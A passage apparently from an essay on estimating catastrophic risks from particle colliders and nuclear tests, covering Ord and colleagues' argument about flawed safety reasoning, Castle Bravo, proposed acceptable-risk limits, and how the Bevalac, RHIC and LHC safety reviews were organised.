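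The figure is therefore the probability of the evidence if the LHC is dangerous. Bayes' rule converts it into the probability we want, that the LHC is dangerous given the evidence. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that physics allows dangerous black holes would, after learning that the star exists, put the chance at about 10⁻⁴⁰. Someone who initially thought it less likely would put the chance lower. So using 10⁻⁴⁰ for P(X|A) is generous to the critics.

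Now put it into the formula, with one chance in 1,000 that the argument is flawed and one chance in 1,000 of disaster if it is:

P(X) = 10⁻⁴⁰ × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The second term is 10³⁴ times larger than the first. If Mangano had counted ten such white dwarfs and reduced his figure to 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, the total would still be one in a million. For the first term to matter, the product of the two numbers in the second would have to be 10⁻⁴⁰ or less, for example if each were about 10⁻²⁰. Nobody could justify that much confidence in an argument about cosmic rays and extra dimensions.

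The one-in-a-million figure comes entirely from two numbers that Ord and colleagues made up to illustrate the method, so it isn't an estimate of the actual risk. The next table shows how the figure changes when those two numbers change.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Total risk if 1 such argument in 100 is flawed | Total risk if 1 such argument in 10,000 is flawed |
|---|---|---|
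| Certain | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 10 trillion |

The risk varies by a factor of 100 across the table's columns and by a factor of a billion down its rows. The evidence about retractions and dosing errors helps to choose a column, but not a row.

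### The verdict on the LHC reviews

Ord and colleagues praised the LHC safety reports for their thoroughness, then asked what one would have to believe to accept them. They took 1,000 expected deaths as an example of the most people would tolerate, leaving open what the right limit would be. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the probability that the argument is flawed and disaster occurs (the second term) then has to stay below about 1.5×10⁻⁷. Even if only one safety argument of this quality in 10,000 has a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent.

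They thought it too bold to go that low without a substantial argument, and found no plausible set of numbers that met the limit. They concluded that the 2008 report should not be the last word, and that a group with expertise beyond theoretical physics should estimate the missing quantities. They expected the LHC to start without this work, and it did.

People who heard the argument often confused the probability of a flaw with the probability of a disaster. Ord presented it at the same Oxford conference, and Reason based the headline *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung* on his estimate that the theories behind the LHC had one chance in 1,000 of being flawed in some important way. Reading that as the chance of destroying the world assumes that a flawed theory makes disaster certain. A correction at the end of the article gives Ord's overall estimate of the chance of disaster as between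 one in 10,000 and one in a million.

If he kept his estimate of one in 1,000 for the chance of a flaw, that range implies that the chance of disaster given a flaw is between one in 10 and one in 1,000. These chances are high for a danger that no established theory predicts, and most of the serious objections are about them.

### Castle Bravo

The clearest documented case of nuclear physicists getting a high-stakes prediction wrong is Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States exploded at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. *Castle Bravo at 60* (Wellerstein 2014) describes it as the first American test of a hydrogen bomb small enough for an aircraft to carry. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. Ord and colleagues give the predicted range as 4 to 8 megatons, so the actual yield was almost twice the upper limit.

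The bomb's fuel contained lithium-6 and lithium-7. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the nucleus splits and produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily. The designers counted on this reaction and treated lithium-7 as inert, but fast neutrons from the explosion split lithium-7 too, producing more tritium and releasing more neutrons. Ord and colleagues classify this as a failure of the model, because the designers understood the general theory but left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy.

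The wind also changed, and the fallout drifted over inhabited islands instead of the open ocean. *Castle Bravo: Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), an official history, reports that the authorities had to evacuate three atolls and that about 665 islanders were overexposed to radiation. The crew of a Japanese fishing boat came home sick, and one later died. Wellerstein notes that people still dispute whether the radiation or the medical treatment killed him.

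The physicists had missed opportunities to learn how far the fallout would travel. Wellerstein found that before Bravo they generally mapped only the small upwind part of the fallout from Pacific tests, because measuring the rest meant covering a great deal of ocean. Their map of a 1952 test of about 10 megatons made the contamination look far more local than it was.

In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) compares this mistake with the 1946 calculation on igniting the atmosphere. He writes that he is glad physicists got the lithium wrong and the nitrogen right. American weapons physicists made both calculations only a few years apart, which raises the question of whether the nitrogen result was partly luck.

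Bravo's yield was 2.5 times the prediction. The lowest safety factor in the 1946 report was 1.6, so an error of the same size in the fusion rate would have reduced it to about 0.6, meaning hot air would gain energy faster than it lost it. This is a good reason not to treat the 1.6 as reassuring by itself. The larger yield also brought bombs closer to the energy needed for ignition. Heating the smallest sphere of air that could sustain a reaction would take about 35 megatons, and Bravo released more than 40 per cent of that.

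But the two calculations differed in other ways. The designers of Bravo wanted a best estimate of the yield, and they counted only the reactions they expected to happen. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wanted an upper limit on the danger, so they assumed that any two nitrogen nuclei that touched would fuse. That assumption ruled out a repeat of the lithium mistake with nitrogen. The case against ignition also had other margins, such as the energy needed to heat trapped radiation, that were many powers of ten larger than Bravo's factor of 2.5.

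Bravo matters to the ignition problem mainly because the 1946 report could also have missed or wrongly dismissed a reaction that would add energy, as the lithium did. Livermore's 1975 simulation removes most of this concern, because it exaggerated the rates of other reactions too. For someone judging the 1946 argument in 1954, Bravo raises P(not A), but it raises P(not A) much less today because later physicists have checked the argument with different methods.

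### Does a flawed argument make disaster likely?

If a safety argument turns out to be wrong, the feared event may still be very improbable, and critics thought Ord and colleagues had neglected this. Johnson, who is sympathetic to Ord and colleagues, concedes that a mistaken assessment would not mean the LHC was dangerous. He therefore describes the figure of one in 10 or one in 100 as a ceiling on the risk, which corresponds to the top row of the table.

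The physicist Michael Peskin wrote in a commentary for APS Physics, an online magazine of the American Physical Society, that no actual theory leads to a black hole that eats the Earth, and that the problem appears only after someone makes a series of guesses about how existing theories might be wrong. He also joked that his well-informed colleagues were planning sabbaticals in Geneva and none were moving to Melbourne. The joke shows how confident they were, but moving to Melbourne would not have protected them if the planet were destroyed.

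In his slides *Black Holes at the LHC*, Mangano lists four conditions that would all have to hold before his astronomical argument was needed, including large extra dimensions and black holes that cannot keep an electric charge. He considers each one unlikely on its own. He also describes *Probing the Improbable* as an example of people using the black-hole case as "an exciting playground" for their theories of risk.

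His list is the kind of substantial argument that Ord and colleagues asked for. Even if the argument from white dwarfs turned out to be wrong, the LHC would still be safe unless all four conditions held. If each had a one in 100 chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance of all four would be one in 100 million, far below the 0.15 per cent that the critics thought too bold.

However, we risk counting the same evidence twice. Ord and colleagues treat evaporation and electric charge as layers of the safety argument itself. If those layers are part of A, the argument fails only when they fail too, so nobody can use them to show that disaster is unlikely after a failure. We can count them as a reason to lower either P(not A) or P(X|not A), and the total should fall in both cases. One in 10,000 seems to reflect them only slightly, since Ord and colleagues chose it as a generous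 figure for arguments of similar apparent quality in general.

It also matters which part of the argument fails. If the only mistake is in the calculation, the accepted theory still implies that the collider is safe, and correcting the mistake will usually show this. If the theory itself is wrong, the feared process may be possible.

| What fails | Chance that it fails | Chance of disaster if it does | Contribution to the risk |
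|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 1 in 100 | 1 in a billion | 10⁻¹¹ |
| Model | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million | 10⁻⁹ |
| Theory | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ |

In this example, errors in theory account for about one failure in 200 but nine-tenths of the risk. Much of the evidence on error rates comes from hospital dosing errors and spreadsheet audits, which concern the kind of failure that adds least to the risk.

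Ord had discussed the chance that a theory is wrong in a post on the Uehiro Centre's blog before the LHC started, *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*. He wrote that physicists of the late 19th century, who had a great deal of evidence for Newton's mechanics, would have said wrongly that there was no chance of an experiment curving space and time, or of lasers ever existing. Physicists today know that their theory is incomplete, because nobody has combined relativity with quantum mechanics, and both would apply to a microscopic black hole.

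The failure of Newton's mechanics is a good reason to expect surprises from the LHC, but it did not make any experiment of the 1880s dangerous, and the new theory agreed with the old one wherever physicists had already tested it. Theories fail fairly often without anything terrible happening. The evidence from old stars is also less vulnerable to errors in current theory than a calculation based on that theory, since the stars would have obeyed the true laws whether or not physicists knew them. Sandberg similarly thought, in a comment on the post, that limits based on observation were less vulnerable to Ord's criticism than predictions.

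### Numbers that nobody can measure

Robert Crease, a Physics World columnist, says in *Unknown unknowns* (2016) that acting on such guesses would be folly. He distinguishes established probabilities, which rest on sound principles and counted outcomes, from "fictive or subjective" ones, which rest on untested assumptions. Coin tosses and human mortality belong to the first group and collider disasters to the second. Someone could also invent a theory of insanity that gives a non-zero chance of poetry driving people to mass murder, but nobody would ban poets because of it.

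He was answering a newspaper article whose writer was vague about what the LHC might do, and his criticism fits that article well. It is less effective against Ord and colleagues. The figure of 10⁻⁴⁰ also depends on assumptions about hypothetical objects, not on a count of past disasters. If fictive probabilities are no guide to action, we have to discard the reassuring ones as well as the worrying ones. The reviews would then consist of theoretical arguments without numbers, and we would still have to decide how much to trust them.

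Ord and colleagues admit that few people know what value to give P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is wrong. They use the formula to work out how small it would have to be for the project to be acceptable, then ask whether anyone can justify a number that low. This can be useful even when no one can measure the number, but only if people can argue about whether it is above or below some threshold. For the LHC, the dispute was over whether the number was nearer to one in 100 or one in 100 million.

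They also apply the formula to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and readers should accept a report's estimate of one in a billion, and a 10 per cent chance that they are right and the risk is one in a million. The overall estimate is then about one in 10 million. They conclude that serious doubt about their method should change the result by no more than a factor of ten.

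This is right about the method but not about the inputs. Someone who accepts the formula but puts the chance of disaster after a flaw at one in a billion, instead of one in 1,000, gets almost the same answer as the report.

### Could the same reasoning stop any experiment?

When Ord gave his talk in Oxford, Mangano objected that he could apply an estimate of one in 1,000 "to everything", according to Reason. Ord replied that the analysis was only for experiments that might end humanity, since people can fix the consequences of other experiments. When the journalist Ronald Bailey asked Ord what other experiment he would apply it to, Ord could not think of one.

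Others made the point with jokes. Johnson quotes the physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed, who said there was a minuscule probability that the LHC "might make dragons that might eat us up", since quantum mechanics gives almost anything a tiny chance of happening. On a physics forum, one contributor calculated that people have opened about a trillion bottles without releasing an angry genie, which shows only that the risk per bottle is below about 10⁻¹². Another contributor, vanesch, thought this point was important and distinguished the objective chance of a disaster from the risk people assign because they don't know enough.

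Johnson calls the dragon argument a straw man. The critics feared black holes, which the collider might make according to published theories, and nobody had asked a court to stop the LHC because of random quantum events. He adds that a tobacco company could use the same trick by pointing out that a cigarette also has a quantum chance of turning into dynamite.

Ord and colleagues answer a similar objection about dropping a pencil. They argue that a falling pencil has no plausible way to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. This works for pencils, genies and dragons, but it requires some standard for what counts as a plausible mechanism, and Ord and colleagues don't supply one. Strangelets and microscopic black holes at least differ from genies in that physicists were writing papers about them before anyone wrote about their safety.

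The computer scientist Scott Aaronson used the cancelling argument against the critics. In *Better safe than sorry*, he jokingly demanded that CERN switch on the LHC at once and keep it running until someone proved that it was safe to turn off. Aliens might visit next year, he wrote, and enslave us for not having found the Higgs boson. He explained his serious point in the comments. The critics assumed that the Earth was more likely to be destroyed if the LHC ran than if it didn't, but nobody can calculate either probability. He called the mistake "premature Bayesianism", by which he meant insisting on a probability for one unlikely event while giving zero to all the related ones that nobody has thought of.

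The economist Robin Hanson replied that Aaronson could not really believe that leaving the LHC off was more likely to cause immediate destruction than turning it on. Aaronson agreed, but said he had no idea which choice made the destruction of civilisation by 2100 more likely, because knowledge from the LHC might help prevent some other disaster.

His version is harder to answer than the jokes because he accepts Ord and colleagues' reasoning and asks them to apply it to both choices. But the critics could describe, step by step, how a collider might destroy the planet, and experts took the description seriously enough to write long papers about it. Nobody has described a particular disaster that the LHC's results would prevent. Unless someone can, it seems reasonable to give the specific danger more weight, even though it may be extremely small.

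### Using independent arguments

Ord and colleagues accept that the chance of a hidden flaw can never fall to zero, but a second argument can make it much smaller. Suppose that two arguments, A₁ and A₂, would each be enough to show that a project is safe. A disaster then becomes a serious possibility only if both fail, and the chance of that is

P(not A₁ and not A₂) = P(not A₁) × P(not A₂|not A₁)

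The last factor is the chance that the second argument fails when the first has failed. It is larger when the two share assumptions, as some layers of the LHC case do. Suppose each argument has one chance in 1,000 of failing, but the second fails in half the cases where the first does. The chance that both fail is then one in 2,000, so the second argument only halves the chance of failure.

Adding more arguments eventually stops helping. Suppose there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of a mistake that would undermine every argument, such as an error in a theory they all use. With two otherwise independent arguments, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that all the arguments fail is about 11 in a million. A third such argument lowers it to about 10 in a million, and further arguments can't lower it below that.

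During a test in 2007, part of one of the LHC's magnet units broke apart because of a design fault that four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002 had missed. Johnson quotes the director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that built the unit, who was "dumbfounded" that the designers had missed a simple balance of forces. If each review had an independent one in 10 chance of overlooking the fault, all four would have done so only once in 10,000 times. It is more likely that the reviewers looked at the same drawings and made the same assumptions.

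Ord and colleagues recommend some ways to make checks more independent:

- Other people should repeat the calculation without seeing the original working.
- Other theories and models should produce the same estimate separately.
- Assessors should test their method on smaller and more common events, where the predictions can be compared with what happened. Full maps of the fallout from earlier Pacific tests would have allowed this before Bravo.
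- One team should try to make an objective assessment, while another tries to show that the project is dangerous, and the two should then criticise each other's work over several rounds.

They think these methods could often reduce the chance of error by several powers of ten. The last method resembles what happened with the colliders, except that nobody organised it. Kent and Plaga volunteered as devil's advocates, and the physicists revised or defended their arguments in response. Plaga published his objection only weeks before the LHC was due to start.

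## How small a risk of global catastrophe is acceptable

Some risk remains even after independent checks, and somebody has to decide whether it is small enough. Physicists had worked hard on estimating the probability of a catastrophe, but Kent wrote in 2003 that nobody seemed ever to have seriously examined how improbable one must be before an experiment may go ahead.

### Why the limit should come first

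None of the bomb or collider assessments compared its result with a limit agreed beforehand. Compton's three in a million comes closest, but the only source for it is Buck's article. The 1946 ignition report contains no limit, and the LHC reviews gave no probability to compare with one. Jaffe and colleagues declined to choose a limit in their revised review.

An earlier accelerator review had the same gap. In the 1970s, physicists at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California wondered whether the Bevalac, a machine that fired heavy nuclei at a target, might create a superdense form of matter that would swallow the Earth. Kapusta (2008), *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, reprints the laboratory's position paper of May 1979. A committee had met for a day and a half and agreed unanimously that the machine would not make such matter, partly because cosmic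 rays had left the Moon intact. The one-page paper gives no probability and sets no limit on acceptable risk.

It matters that the limit is set before the risk is estimated, because almost any small number sounds reassuring when there is nothing to compare it with. If Jaffe and colleagues had had an agreed limit of one in a billion, they would hardly have called their first bounds a comfortable margin. The order matters even more when the evidence gives a range of bounds, as the Moon did for RHIC, because anyone who set the limit last could choose a bound to fit it. With a limit set in advance, assessors also know when they need more evidence before the work starts. AI developers now attempt to set such limits with their published risk thresholds.

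Kent adds that if scientists clear an experiment without reference to any existing risk threshold, the public may reasonably suspect that the clearance is public relations for a decision already made.

### How many deaths the bounds allow

Kent calculated 120 expected deaths from the exploding-stars bound, but the lunar bound of 10⁻⁵ allows 60,000 and the one of 2×10⁻⁶ allows 12,000. Only the most favourable lunar bound, 2×10⁻¹¹, gives less than one, about an eighth of a death.

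Kent then replaced the small chance of killing everyone with the certain death of the expected number of people. Two principles justify this. People are normally averse to risk, so they prefer a certain loss to a gamble with the same average loss. Society also treats the loss of many lives at once as at least as bad as the same number of separate deaths. A 2×10⁻⁸ chance of killing six billion people is therefore at least as bad as the certain death of 120.

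Suppose RHIC were certain to kill some number of people, say through a radiation leak. Kent guessed that most people would let it run only if that number were below about ten, and he thought it clear that no government would have authorised 120 deaths. Anyone who refuses to trade 120 lives for RHIC knows what it is for, so this judgement already takes the collider's benefits into account. Governments do approve tunnels and dams that will probably kill some workers, but the workers chose the job, whereas most of the people at risk from a collider have no say in it.

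On this reasoning a risk is negligible only if it is far below 1.6×10⁻¹⁰, the probability at which one death is expected.

### A limit borrowed from radioactive waste

To find out what limit existing policy would imply, Kent turned to the UK National Radiological Protection Board's rules for burying solid radioactive waste. The rules cap the risk of serious harm at 10⁻⁵ a year and tell operators to keep reducing it until it falls below 10⁻⁶. These figures apply to the few people, or few hundred, whose location or habits expose them most. Kent summarised the policy as forbidding a risk above 10⁻⁶ a year of killing about five people. Scaling this up to six billion people gives

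10⁻⁶ × 5 ÷ 6,000,000,000 ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year

This figure gives no weight to future generations and assumes society is indifferent between a gamble and a certain loss of the same average size. A society that dislikes gambling with very large losses would want a lower limit. Kent did not quantify risk aversion, and said only that the acceptable probability should be much smaller than 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

The weak point is the scaling, because rules like these protect each exposed person. For example, one of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals is that a power plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to nearby residents' risk of accidental death, or about 5×10⁻⁷ a year. If such a limit applies to each individual, however many others share the danger, a collider with a 10⁻⁶ chance per year of killing everyone would just satisfy the waste rules.

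That result is hard to accept, since it treats killing five people and killing everyone as equally serious. But scaling is odd too, because it limits expected deaths to about five millionths of a death per year. At $2 million per life, that is worth about $10, and it is hard to believe that regulators meant to set the limit that low. The total is so small because few people live near a waste site. The comparison shows that the collider physicists used a far looser standard than radiation regulators did, but it doesn't establish 10⁻¹⁵ as the right limit.

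### Counting future lives

The destruction of the Earth would also prevent future generations from existing. Kent supposed that about 10¹⁰ people, each living 100 years, could inhabit the planet for another billion years:

10¹⁰ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁷ lives

That is ten million times the present population, so the limit falls from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻²² a year. He called the calculation crude. If humanity lasted only another million years, the same method would give 10⁻¹⁹ a year.

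Whether to count future lives at all matters more than how long the future will be. Kent noted that the waste rules give future people at least as much protection as people alive now. But those rules protect people who will exist, while the victims here would never be born. He conceded that it is difficult to say who is harmed, and suggested asking instead whether a disaster that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed almost everyone and left the planet habitable. Anyone who thinks so places a high value on future lives, because the immediate death toll is nearly the same. Without that view, there is little reason to require a risk below 10⁻¹⁵.

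### Posner's cost-benefit analysis

Richard Posner, a US federal appeals judge and law professor, weighed the danger against the collider's benefits in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, a review of the book, sets out the sums:

- **Loss:** six billion deaths, doubled to allow for future lives, at $50,000 each, come to $600 trillion.
- **Risk:** a 10⁻⁷ chance per year makes the expected loss $60 million a year, or about $500 million over ten years after discounting at 3 per cent.
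- **Benefit:** the collider yields $250 million a year and costs $1.7 billion, which leaves about $400 million.

Subtracting the risk turns the $400 million gain into a $100 million loss. Parson showed how easily the answer changes. If the benefits are $200 million a year instead of $250 million, the collider isn't worth building even if it is safe. With the bound from exploding stars, 2×10⁻⁹ a year, the risk costs only $10 million and the collider is worthwhile again. With the most favourable lunar bound, the risk costs $10,000. Posner interpolated his 10⁻⁷ between upper bounds, so it was not an estimate of the danger.

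The dollar value assigned to a life matters just as much. Posner cut it a hundredfold for risks below one in a million, partly because people tend to ignore such small risks. Parson found none of his reasons persuasive. At $2 million per life, the figure Posner used for a smaller but likelier asteroid strike, the loss is 40 times greater than at his reduced value. The risk would then cost about $400 million even with the bound from exploding stars, which cancels the entire gain.

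Posner also compared what society spends on avoiding a disaster with the loss the disaster would cause. This works for asteroids because astronomers know roughly how often asteroids strike. Spending $4 million a year to avoid a $3 quadrillion loss would make sense if the annual chance of that loss were about one in 800 million, but a two-kilometre asteroid hits about once in 250,000 years, so society should probably spend more. The same comparison can't be made for strangelets because the frequency of a strangelet disaster is unknown.

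Parson doubted that such calculations would decide whether to build a collider. He thought people would decide by weighing prudence against the pursuit of knowledge, and might construct the numbers afterwards to justify their choice. This is a good reason to settle the risk limit, the value of a life and the treatment of future generations before anyone calculates the risk. Posner proposed a federal board that could forbid research posing an "undue risk to human survival", but the passage Kapusta quotes gives no figure for "undue".

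### Limits and bounds side by side

The table divides each ten-year figure by ten to give a chance per year. Expected deaths assume a population of about six billion, except in Compton's row. The break-even rows reverse Posner's calculation by dividing the collider's net benefit of about $50 million a year by the loss from a catastrophe.

| Figure | Limit or bound | Chance of catastrophe per year | Expected deaths per year |
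|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy ions at the LHC, by the exploding-stars method | Bound | 10⁻⁴ | 600,000 |
| Compton's threshold, as Buck reported it | Limit | 3×10⁻⁶ (for one test) | 7,000 (for one test, 1945 population) |
| RHIC, from the Moon, iron at RHIC's energy | Bound | 10⁻⁶ | 6,000 |
| RHIC, from the Moon, "gold" on iron | Bound | 2×10⁻⁷ | 1,200 |
| Posner's break-even, $50,000 per life | Limit | 8×10⁻⁸ | 500 |
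| Natural risk from 10-kilometre asteroids | Limit, if used as a test | 1 to 2×10⁻⁸ | 60 to 120 |
| 1,000 expected deaths in all, the example Ord and colleagues used | Limit | 1.5×10⁻⁸ | 100 |
| Posner's break-even, $2 million per life | Limit | 2×10⁻⁹ | 12 |
| RHIC, from exploding stars | Bound | 2×10⁻⁹ | 12 |
| One expected death in ten years | Limit | 1.6×10⁻¹¹ | 0.1 |
| RHIC, from the Moon, iron at lower energy | Bound | 2×10⁻¹² | 0.01 |
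| Kent, from the waste rules | Limit | 10⁻¹⁵ | 6×10⁻⁶ |
| Kent, with future lives | Limit | 10⁻²² | 6×10⁻¹³ |
| Vacuum decay at RHIC | Bound | 2×10⁻³⁷ | 10⁻²⁷ |

The limits differ by a factor of more than 10¹⁶, so the choice of limit matters as much as any choice the physicists made about iron and gold. The vacuum-decay bound easily meets both of Kent's last two limits, but no strangelet bound meets either.

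### Could anyone meet such limits?

Gary Feldman, a Harvard physicist, rejected risk-benefit analysis, telling The Harvard Crimson that it "is only useful if the risk is non-zero". The physical chance of catastrophe may well be zero, but a decision-maker needs a credence that allows for mistakes in the theory.

Allowing for flaws in the safety argument makes the strict limits nearly impossible to meet. Over a ten-year run, a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year permits a total risk of 10⁻¹⁴. If the argument has one chance in 1,000 of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 10⁻¹¹. If the limit also counts future lives, that chance must be below 10⁻¹⁸. Even the vacuum-decay bound fails this test, because the argument behind it could also be flawed.

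Kent heard a related objection, that his limits were Utopian and would stop many activities besides colliders. He replied that regulators already used limits of 10⁻⁶ quite widely, and that careful work could probably push the risk from specific mechanisms many powers of ten lower. He accepted that some interesting experiments might be delayed or never happen. He would reconsider the policy if it proved impossible to apply consistently, but he wanted to see specific examples first.

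His reply is reasonable for published bounds but doesn't address hidden flaws. Regulators could apply a strict limit to the bound itself and separately require independent arguments to guard against error. They would then have to admit that the total risk could still exceed the limit even when the bound meets it.

Some officials at CERN and Brookhaven favoured an easier standard, under which a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. According to Parson, impacts large enough to kill most or all people happen every 50 to 100 million years. The exploding-stars bound is tight enough for RHIC to pass this test, but the weaker lunar bounds are not. Kent objected that people could learn to deflect asteroids, so the risk from them is not unavoidable. The test also doesn't limit total risk, because a hundred new activities could each pass it and together exceed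 the risk from asteroids many times over.

### When waiting is also dangerous

All these limits assume that inaction is safe. It was not in 1942, when the Americans feared that Germany would build the bomb first. Kent read Compton's figure as roughly the highest risk acceptable for the sake of winning the war. A three-in-a-million chance of killing all 2.3 billion people then alive amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. The war killed some 60 million people in six years, or nearly 30,000 a day. Counting only people then alive, a test that shortened the war by one day would have been worth a risk at Compton's limit.

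Counting future lives reverses the answer. With Kent's 10¹⁷ lives at stake, a risk of three in a million means an expected loss of 300 billion lives, far more than any war could take. Compton takes that side in his memoir, writing that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run a chance of ending mankind. He can't have meant this literally if he also set a limit above zero. The comparison was also weaker by the time of Trinity, because Germany had surrendered in May 1945.

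No enemy makes it urgent to run a collider. Kent accepted that a collider's discoveries might one day save many lives, and that the chance of this may not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵, although they could also cause unforeseen harm. But the possible benefits are not a reason to run the machine this year rather than later. On Posner's figures, delaying ten years of benefits by one year costs about 3 per cent of their value, or about $60 million, ignoring the cost of maintaining the idle machine. He put the cost of the risk at about $500 million. Kent thought that more theoretical research, perhaps with cautious trial experiments before the full programme, could almost certainly have tightened the bounds on RHIC's risk very significantly.

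## Who reviewed the colliders and what the courts did

No regulator was responsible for making Brookhaven or CERN wait for that research. Each laboratory chose the reviewers for its own machine, then decided on their advice to switch it on. Opponents who distrusted this arrangement went to court.

### A closed meeting at Berkeley

Kapusta, who was a graduate student at Berkeley when the Bevalac accelerator started up, traces the worry behind its 1978 review to the theorists T. D. Lee and Gian-Carlo Wick. In 1974 they suggested that strongly compressed nuclear matter might settle into a denser state, possibly one more stable than ordinary nuclei. At a conference that year someone asked, "If this matter could exist, what if it could also grow?" The participants discussed the question briefly and reached no conclusion.

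The question came up again in November 1977, when a physicist mentioned the exchange at a Berkeley symposium. Bernard Harvey, who ran the laboratory's nuclear science division, then recruited a committee, which met in January 1978. By then the Bevalac had been colliding light nuclei for about three years. The more worrying experiments, with uranium, did not begin until 1981.

Harvey himself sat on the committee, along with a member of the laboratory's staff and a retired colleague. Lee was also a member, so he was judging a danger that followed from his own idea. The other three came from MIT, Stony Brook and the Berkeley campus.

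Few physicists ever saw the committee's reassuring one-page paper. When Kapusta asked the laboratory for it, the director's office could not find a copy, and he got one from a colleague. In 1993, fifteen years after the committee met, two physicists wrote in the magazine *Physics Today* that "meetings were held behind closed doors" to decide whether to abort the experiments, in a passage Kapusta had drafted for them. The FBI then put both men on its list of possible targets of the Unabomber, who was mailing bombs to scientists and engineers.

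### From a reader's letter to a committee of four

The RHIC review began with letters from two worried readers of *Scientific American*, which had described the collider in March 1999. One of them, Walter Wagner, had calculated that RHIC's energy was too low to make a black hole, but asked whether he could be wrong. The magazine printed his letter in July with Wilczek's reply, which dismissed black holes and brought up strangelets.

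On 18 July the *Sunday Times* of London ran the story under the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". It quoted John Nelson, a physicist at the University of Birmingham, as calling any risk "astonishingly unlikely" but saying he could not prove there was none. Years later Kapusta repeated the quotation in an after-dinner talk on a boat in Budapest, and a man at the far end shouted that he was John Nelson and the newspaper had misquoted him.

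Before the end of July, Marburger asked for a review, and the four physicists finished it by late September. In *The Black Hole Case*, a law-review article about the attempts to stop the LHC, Johnson (2009) sees a pattern of laboratories commissioning safety arguments because the press had taken an interest, and publishing them in time for the machine's schedule.

### Who sat on the reviews

| Review | Who chose the reviewers | Who they were |
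|---|---|---|
| Bevalac, 1978 | The head of the laboratory's nuclear science division | Seven physicists, including him, one of the laboratory's staff and a retired colleague |
| RHIC, 1999 | Brookhaven's director | Four physicists, none of them employed by Brookhaven |
| LHC, 2003 | CERN's director-general | Six physicists, one of them from CERN |
| LHC, 2008 | CERN's management | Five physicists, all from CERN's theory division |

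Posner doubted that the RHIC reviewers were disinterested. Kapusta defends them by pointing out that the two experimenters, Busza and Sandweiss, had never to his knowledge worked in the same collaboration, and that the two theorists, Jaffe and Wilczek, had never written a paper together. This is evidence that they were independent of each other, but Posner doubted their independence from the collider. Sandweiss had led a search for strangelets at Brookhaven's older accelerator, and Busza led one of the experiments about to start at RHIC.

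Francesco Calogero, an Italian theorist and former head of the Pugwash Conferences on nuclear disarmament, discussed the question privately with many colleagues. He wrote in 2000 that most seemed "more concerned with the public relations impact" of what people said than with complete objectivity. He proposed that Brookhaven appoint two opposing teams, an idea that Ord and colleagues later took up.

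CERN had a stake in RHIC's safety as well. Three CERN theorists wrote the paper on exploding stars, and CERN was building its own heavy-ion machine. Johnson observes that CERN's own interests may therefore have played a part in clearing RHIC.

By 2008 CERN no longer presented its reviewers as independent. Mangano belonged to the review group, which relied on the black-hole paper he had written with Giddings. Giddings had no official post at CERN while they wrote it, though CERN had granted him a visiting position in 2006 and he held it in 2009. CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, which advises the laboratory on its research, checked the paper and the group's report before their public release.

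The claims became stronger at each stage, although the evidence stayed the same. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever", the review group wrote of "no conceivable danger", and the policy committee described the work as "proof" that excluded "any possibility" of harm. The committee was the furthest from the calculation, and its version was the easiest for an official to read and repeat.

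### The secret report and the public one

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, compared the secret 1946 ignition report with the RHIC review on the blog Overcoming Bias and preferred the ignition report. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote it for colleagues, looked for the worst case, and ended by admitting that they might have missed something. The RHIC reviewers wrote for a public that the laboratory wanted to reassure.

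Yudkowsky blamed the audience for the difference. He argued that a scientist can no longer admit the slightest doubt in public, because "just by asking the question, you're threatening the funding of your whole field". He concluded that people will get an honest assessment only if the project is classified, the report is for scientists alone, and nobody else sees it for fifty years. In the discussion he added that both fears had deserved a careful analysis but not a ban. He thought opponents of technology tend to use such an analysis to argue for a ban, which makes scientists reluctant to start the analysis.

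According to a remark quoted in the discussion, Wilczek had to join the committee "to pay the wages of his sin", which was mentioning strangelets in the first place. A reader concluded that a practising scientist should never admit to a risk.

Other readers doubted that secrecy explained the candour. One suggested that the bomb physicists were free to mention a remaining danger because the military would fund their work whatever they wrote. They also had less to lose because bombs had already exploded safely by then. Another reader pointed out that a secret assessment, however honest, can't help a society decide which risks to take.

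The later history of the RHIC review is better evidence against Yudkowsky's remedy. After Kent criticised the first version, the same four people published a more cautious one. Kent could not have criticised a classified report, and outsiders had to wait 27 years to check the 1946 calculation. Yudkowsky was right that the first version overstated its evidence, but letting critics read it seems to have helped more than secrecy would have.

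### The case for specialist reviewers

Particle physicists were chosen as reviewers mainly because hardly anyone else could follow the arguments. John Ellis, a member of CERN's 2008 group, thought that even well-educated physicists from other fields might not be able to follow Giddings and Mangano's paper. The RHIC reviewers included Jaffe, who had helped to develop the theory of strange matter in the 1980s, and it would have been odd to exclude him because of that expertise.

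Kapusta adds that physicists enjoy attacking each other's calculations, so a physicist would expect such a committee to be fair. The reviewers also had a strong interest in being right, because a catastrophe would have killed them and their families.

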